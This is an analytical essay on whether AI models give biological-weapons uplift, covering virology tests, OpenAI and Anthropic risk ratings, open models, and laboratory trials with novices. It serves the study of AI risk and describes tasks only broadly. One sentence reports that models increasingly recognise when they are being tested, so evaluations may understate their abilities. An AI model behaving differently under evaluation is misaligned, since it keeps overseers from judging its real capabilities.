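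The virologists' own score makes it hard to treat the VCT as a measure of danger. They work with viruses for a living but gave the agreed answer less than a quarter of the time, so someone can evidently be competent in a laboratory and do badly on the test. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer reflects the consensus of several specialists, which any one specialist often misses, whereas a model has learned from the whole field. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, so even higher scores may become difficult to interpret.

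The test leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as some virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous to include. All the techniques it covers are used daily in legitimate research, and SecureBio stresses that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can get materials, work without attracting attention or carry out an attack.

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that only an expert would know enough to ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same chatbots can help a beginner reach the point where they get stuck. That is plausible, though only a study of beginners could confirm it.

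AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) went much further, claiming that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists were now available to hundreds of millions of people. But access to an adviser does not give a user the adviser's skill. The article concedes that no freely available model could make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

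### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the month of the veto, and rated its risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "medium". It had rated GPT-4o "low" a month before. Under the company's policy at the time, a "medium" model could meaningfully help experts make a known threat, and a "high" model could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before releasing a "high" model, but not a "medium" one.

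OpenAI's case for stopping at "medium" was that making such a weapon takes laboratory skills that a model can't replace. Critics objected that its tests couldn't establish this. A written test can rule out danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests:

| Subject | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79% |
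| Practical knowledge missing from published papers | 69% | Not reported |
| Multi-step DNA cloning problems | 39% | 60% |

OpenAI's o1-preview did about as well as experts on protocols. The questions on practical knowledge had no expert score for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the model had failed them. It fell clearly short only on the cloning problems, but these came from a test of how well models could assist professional biologists, and a model might fail them and still be useful to a beginner. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before finishing the study. The critics had shown that OpenAI lacked good evidence for saying the model wasn't dangerous, but they hadn't shown that it was.

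Similar tests can also show quite different gaps between the same two models. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the protocol test, 53% to 48%. On BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high, 17% to 7%.

In April 2025, OpenAI still rated o3 below "High" for biology, according to BGR, although o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT. The two results are compatible because OpenAI defines "High" in terms of meaningful help to novices with basic training. In June, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach that level (Fortune, 2025).

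OpenAI first applied the "High" rating for biology in July, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company called this a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the matching safeguards anyway. Five months later, it was still describing a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of that ability, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

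### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In an interview reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that making a dangerous virus with the model's help "might be possible".

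The decision rested partly on written tests and partly on the planning trial that California's working group had left out of its report. In that trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it, though a plan with the higher score could still fail. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. From this evidence, Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3.

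By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which require much rarer expertise. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In a summary dated October 2, Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model.

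Anthropic also treated Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, as meeting CB-1. It had first applied this caution to Opus 4, its best model at the time, seventeen months earlier. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, so this rating is weaker evidence of what people could do with the model.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model fell below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, though the judges didn't consider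 any plan fully viable.

### "Reached" and "could not be ruled out"

In 2025, the companies took precautions without knowing whether their models were dangerous enough to need them. People who cite those decisions as proof that models could already guide a novice to a biological weapon are claiming more than the companies did.

| Model | Decision | What the developer claimed about people with basic training |
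|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | "Medium" | The model doesn't meaningfully help them |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | Substantial help can't be ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" | No definitive evidence of meaningful help |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 safeguards | Treated as significantly helping them make known weapons |

Anthropic's wording in 2026 is stronger than in 2025, but "treated as" still describes a decision about safeguards, not a measurement. The distinction matters more to a legislator than to a company choosing its filters, which can reasonably add them when it is unsure because it can remove them later. A legislator who wants to ban a release would need to know how likely the danger is, and "could not be ruled out" doesn't give a likelihood.

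### Open models

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model could become if someone removed its safeguards and trained it further. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable in biology as they could make it. That version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", and added little to what other open models could already do.

This was a better test for an open release than RAND's, which left the chatbots' safeguards in place. But OpenAI's reassurance depended on its own rating of o3 and on a comparison with other open models that becomes easier to pass as those models improve.

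In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months, a little less than the six months in the Astral Codex Ten essay. If the same lag holds for biology, an open model comparable to Claude Opus 4 would have appeared by about the autumn of 2025, and NTIA's "policymaking runway" would be about four months.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, "Limited" for biological weapons. The rating means that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threat beyond that from comparable open models. Anthropic's CB-1 rating instead depends on what a model could help someone do, regardless of what else is available. A model could therefore meet CB-1 and still be "Limited" if enough equally capable open models were already available.

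In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). If they had been running an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had little chance of noticing, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The public has only Anthropic's account of what the scientists were doing. Their training matters to the dispute because most of the 2023 warnings were about untrained people.

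### Amodei's forecast after three years

Amodei forecast in 2023 that between July 2025 and July 2026, AI systems without adequate safeguards might "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack.

He was about right on when the leading companies would start treating the danger as real. His own company strengthened its safeguards two months before the period began, and OpenAI followed in the period's first month. Models had also acquired expert-level knowledge of practical virology earlier than most specialists had expected.

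Amodei's strongest claim, that a model can fill in all the missing pieces, remains unproven. Nobody has published a demonstration of a model doing this, even with its safeguards off. The biologists using Mythos Preview didn't produce a fully viable plan, and novices in a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models got little measurable help with the core tasks. In a later essay quoted by Transformer, Amodei still wrote about what might happen "if" malicious people had an easy way to kill millions.

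Amodei appears to have been right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but the evidence doesn't yet support his full claim. Much of the evidence in his favour comes from Anthropic. The VCT is more independent, although SecureBio had close ties to the exercises behind the 2023 warnings.

### Disputes over the ratings

The simplest objection is that companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold.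 Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to say that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers and still place it below the threshold.

Outsiders can check some of this work. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and anyone with the VCT questions can run them on an open model. The verdicts on novel weapons are harder to check. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's conclusion depended on labour-intensive evaluations, which few outsiders could afford to repeat. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could help, but Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, twice the government's contribution.

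Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its earlier verdict. The disclosure suggests the company is candid, but it is also a reason not to assume that a safeguard works because a developer has announced it.

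Some critics had suspected since 2023 that AI companies benefited from alarm. High risk ratings are more credible than speeches because they cost the company something. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 also restrict some biology research with legitimate uses, so Anthropic is presumably losing some business to them. In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its best models had abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk it can think of, so this warning is weaker evidence than it looks.

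Commercial motives can also push a rating down. A company about to release a model saves money and keeps customers if the model is rated below the next threshold. A developer of open models may have to keep the weights private if it finds a serious danger. A company's claims that other developers' models are dangerous, or that its own next model is safe, therefore deserve the most scepticism.

The objection that most tests measure knowledge is the hardest to answer. The planning trials partly answer it, since they measure what people do with a model, and they have found larger effects than RAND and OpenAI did in January 2024. But they still end with a written plan. Tests may also understate what models can do, because, as Transformer notes, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic admitted in early 2026 that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation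 translates into real world uplift". Researchers can learn this only by testing what people can do in a laboratory.

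## Trials in a physical laboratory

In 2023, Yann LeCun asked whether someone with a chatbot's advice would know how to do the hard laboratory work. Neither of the January 2024 studies could settle that question. In 2025, two American teams each tested it by giving some novices a chatbot and the internet, giving others only the internet, and checking what they could do in a laboratory.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

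*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the smaller study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The researchers recruited ten of the laboratory's employees with no experience of laboratory biology and split them at random into two groups of five. Each person had to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. One group could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

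Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. A final chemical test detected the right protein in the samples of three people with o1 and two without it.

Even if o1 made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in its group by chance about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. They said the study was too small to establish uplift, and although they called the results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

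In an early version of the exercise, the team observed that volunteers using ChatGPT with vision and voice features often got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 largely avoided this problem, but some people said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

The pilot task was also too easy. If most people can finish without a model, a study has little room to show that a model helps, so the researchers recommended tasks that hardly anyone can do unaided.

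### Eight weeks in Cambridge

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 participants also had what were then the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which made the trial more relevant to open models than RAND's. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.

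Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but no instruction in biology. They attempted five harmless tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to choose the methods and materials themselves. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

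A trial's primary endpoint is the result that researchers choose in advance to answer their main question. Here it was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Someone who fails at any of these can't build a virus, so this endpoint reflected the risk more closely than an average score would have. Choosing it in advance also avoided a dispute about which measure should count, like the one that followed OpenAI's trial.

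| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

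Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% of people to about 12%, would have given a significant result only 36% of the time. A tripling would have done so only 73% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The group with models would have been ahead if two more of its members had succeeded.

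Before the trial, Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, had defined a danger level for AI. One criterion was that AI would enable another 10% of people with science degrees to make influenza. In the trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the change in the core success rate was a gain of 6.9 percentage points, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. Most participants had not finished a degree, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not meet that criterion.

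### Signs of a smaller benefit

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

The result for growing cells would not have been significant if Hong and colleagues had corrected for testing four tasks separately, as OpenAI had corrected for its 50 tests. They argued that each task was a distinct skill and needed no correction. They also used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and requires weaker evidence to find one. They chose that test before the trial began, so the choice was not made to suit the data, but the result is still best treated as tentative and worth testing further.

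The researchers also broke the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. A few capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead at almost every step.

The figure people quote most in favour of uplift is an estimate that AI models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task. Hong and colleagues produced it after seeing how few people had finished. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with initial assumptions to work out how probable different effects are, and pooled all five tasks so that the results on each informed the estimates for the others. The estimate had a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, with a probability of about 85% that the true effect was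 positive.

An improvement of that size would raise a success rate of 12% to about 17%. But the estimate is for a "typical" task of this kind, and five tasks are few to generalise from. The same model gave a separate estimate of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, for how much more likely a novice would be to complete the whole core sequence. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect.

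A sceptic could therefore accurately cite the trial's main result, in which the group with models did slightly worse, and a safety advocate could as accurately cite the figure of 1.4 or the researchers' conclusion that models were "associated with a modest performance benefit". The main result uses a measure the researchers chose beforehand, while the 1.4 uses far more of the data. Together, they are good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, and weak evidence that they helped a little.

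### Why good answers did not become good results

Some of the models in the trial had outscored most expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The same month Active Site published its results, Zhang and colleagues reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that models had raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the two papers the most rigorous attempts yet to study the subject empirically. The two papers' results are compatible because several things can go wrong between a model's answer and a finished experiment.

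Experts write the questions in a written test, using precise technical language and including the relevant details, but a novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph might have shown a problem they couldn't describe. But participants who used the models more, or sent more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

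Novices also struggle to notice mistakes. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the error before ordering anything.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. As the weeks passed, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Anyone who judges uplift by asking people whether a chatbot helped them, or would have, could easily be misled.

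The length of the trial may also have affected the results. If models got people further without getting them to the end, more of them might have finished with another eight weeks, or they might equally have stayed stuck at the hardest step. In assembling DNA, the group with models was ahead at every step except the last.

The results across tasks do not fit easily with a simple theory of tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive takes careful hands and a practised eye, yet more than half the people with only the internet learned to do it, and models seemed to help most there. The models did worst at assembling DNA, which is much closer to a written test because it depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. Similarly, the only exception to the gains Zhang and colleagues found was a long-form virology exercise, in which novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored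 0.58. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in long chains of decisions, and only partly in manual skill.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers can fix wrong advice, whereas better advice would do little to make up for a lack of hands-on skill. The researchers also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but they graded only the advice, and nobody has shown that novices would have succeeded with it.

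### What harmless tasks can tell us

Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be irresponsible, so both teams used harmless stand-ins. Active Site chose a virus that can't replicate by itself and is generally considered easier to build than influenza. Few participants completed even this task, so fewer would probably complete a harder one under the same conditions.

The 5% and 7% success rates are not estimates of an attacker's chances, because an attacker would work under different conditions. The trial made the work easier by supplying a working laboratory and the materials and by dividing the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to set up a laboratory or join the results into one project. But they could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined attacker could keep going for years or recruit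 someone more capable.

Neither trial provides much evidence about people with training. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, earlier experience made no clear difference to how much models helped participants grow cells, but they all had so little experience that the result barely tests this idea. People with more skill also have less left to learn, so the benefit might be greatest for people somewhere between novice and expert. No published trial in a physical laboratory has tested people in that range.

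The trials bear directly on the 2023 warnings about untrained people. They also support RAND's impression that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. In both groups, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of successfully growing cells.

### Better trials with the same limits

The Active Site trial improved on the studies of January 2024. It tested practical work, it had about three times as many people in each group as OpenAI's trial, and its researchers registered their main question in advance. But its gain in sensitivity was smaller than its size suggests. OpenAI and RAND scored each answer or plan, so each one added some information about how well people had done. On Active Site's main measure, 144 of the 153 participants failed, and that measure did not distinguish among them.

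The two laboratory studies also show how hard it is to choose a good task. Most people could do the Los Alamos task without a model, while hardly anyone could complete Active Site's sequence even with one. Ideally, many people could do the task with a model but almost no one could without it. Researchers can't know whether a task meets that standard until they know how much the model helps.

The newer trials also tested models that were outdated by the time the results came out. RAND and Active Site each published about six months after the summer in which their chatbots were current. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only days earlier and, according to Transformer, described it as its strongest biology model so far. Los Alamos took longer, and the model it tested, o1, was about a year old when its results came out.

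As of late 2026, no hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models is publicly known, though one may be under way or unpublished. Transformer reported in February that the leading companies were investing in laboratory trials, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the 2025 trial for its account of laboratory uplift. Tests published since then have mostly examined the models by themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in which AI systems interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than a multiple-choice test is, but they don't involve novices.

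The Los Alamos team proposed a compromise because trials with people take too long to repeat for every new model. Researchers would run a few large trials, identify exactly where a model helps or misleads people, and use those points to build a quick test for later models. The rereading of Active Site's transcripts is a first step toward such a test. The test would still need to be checked against new trials from time to time, since people are also getting better at using chatbots.
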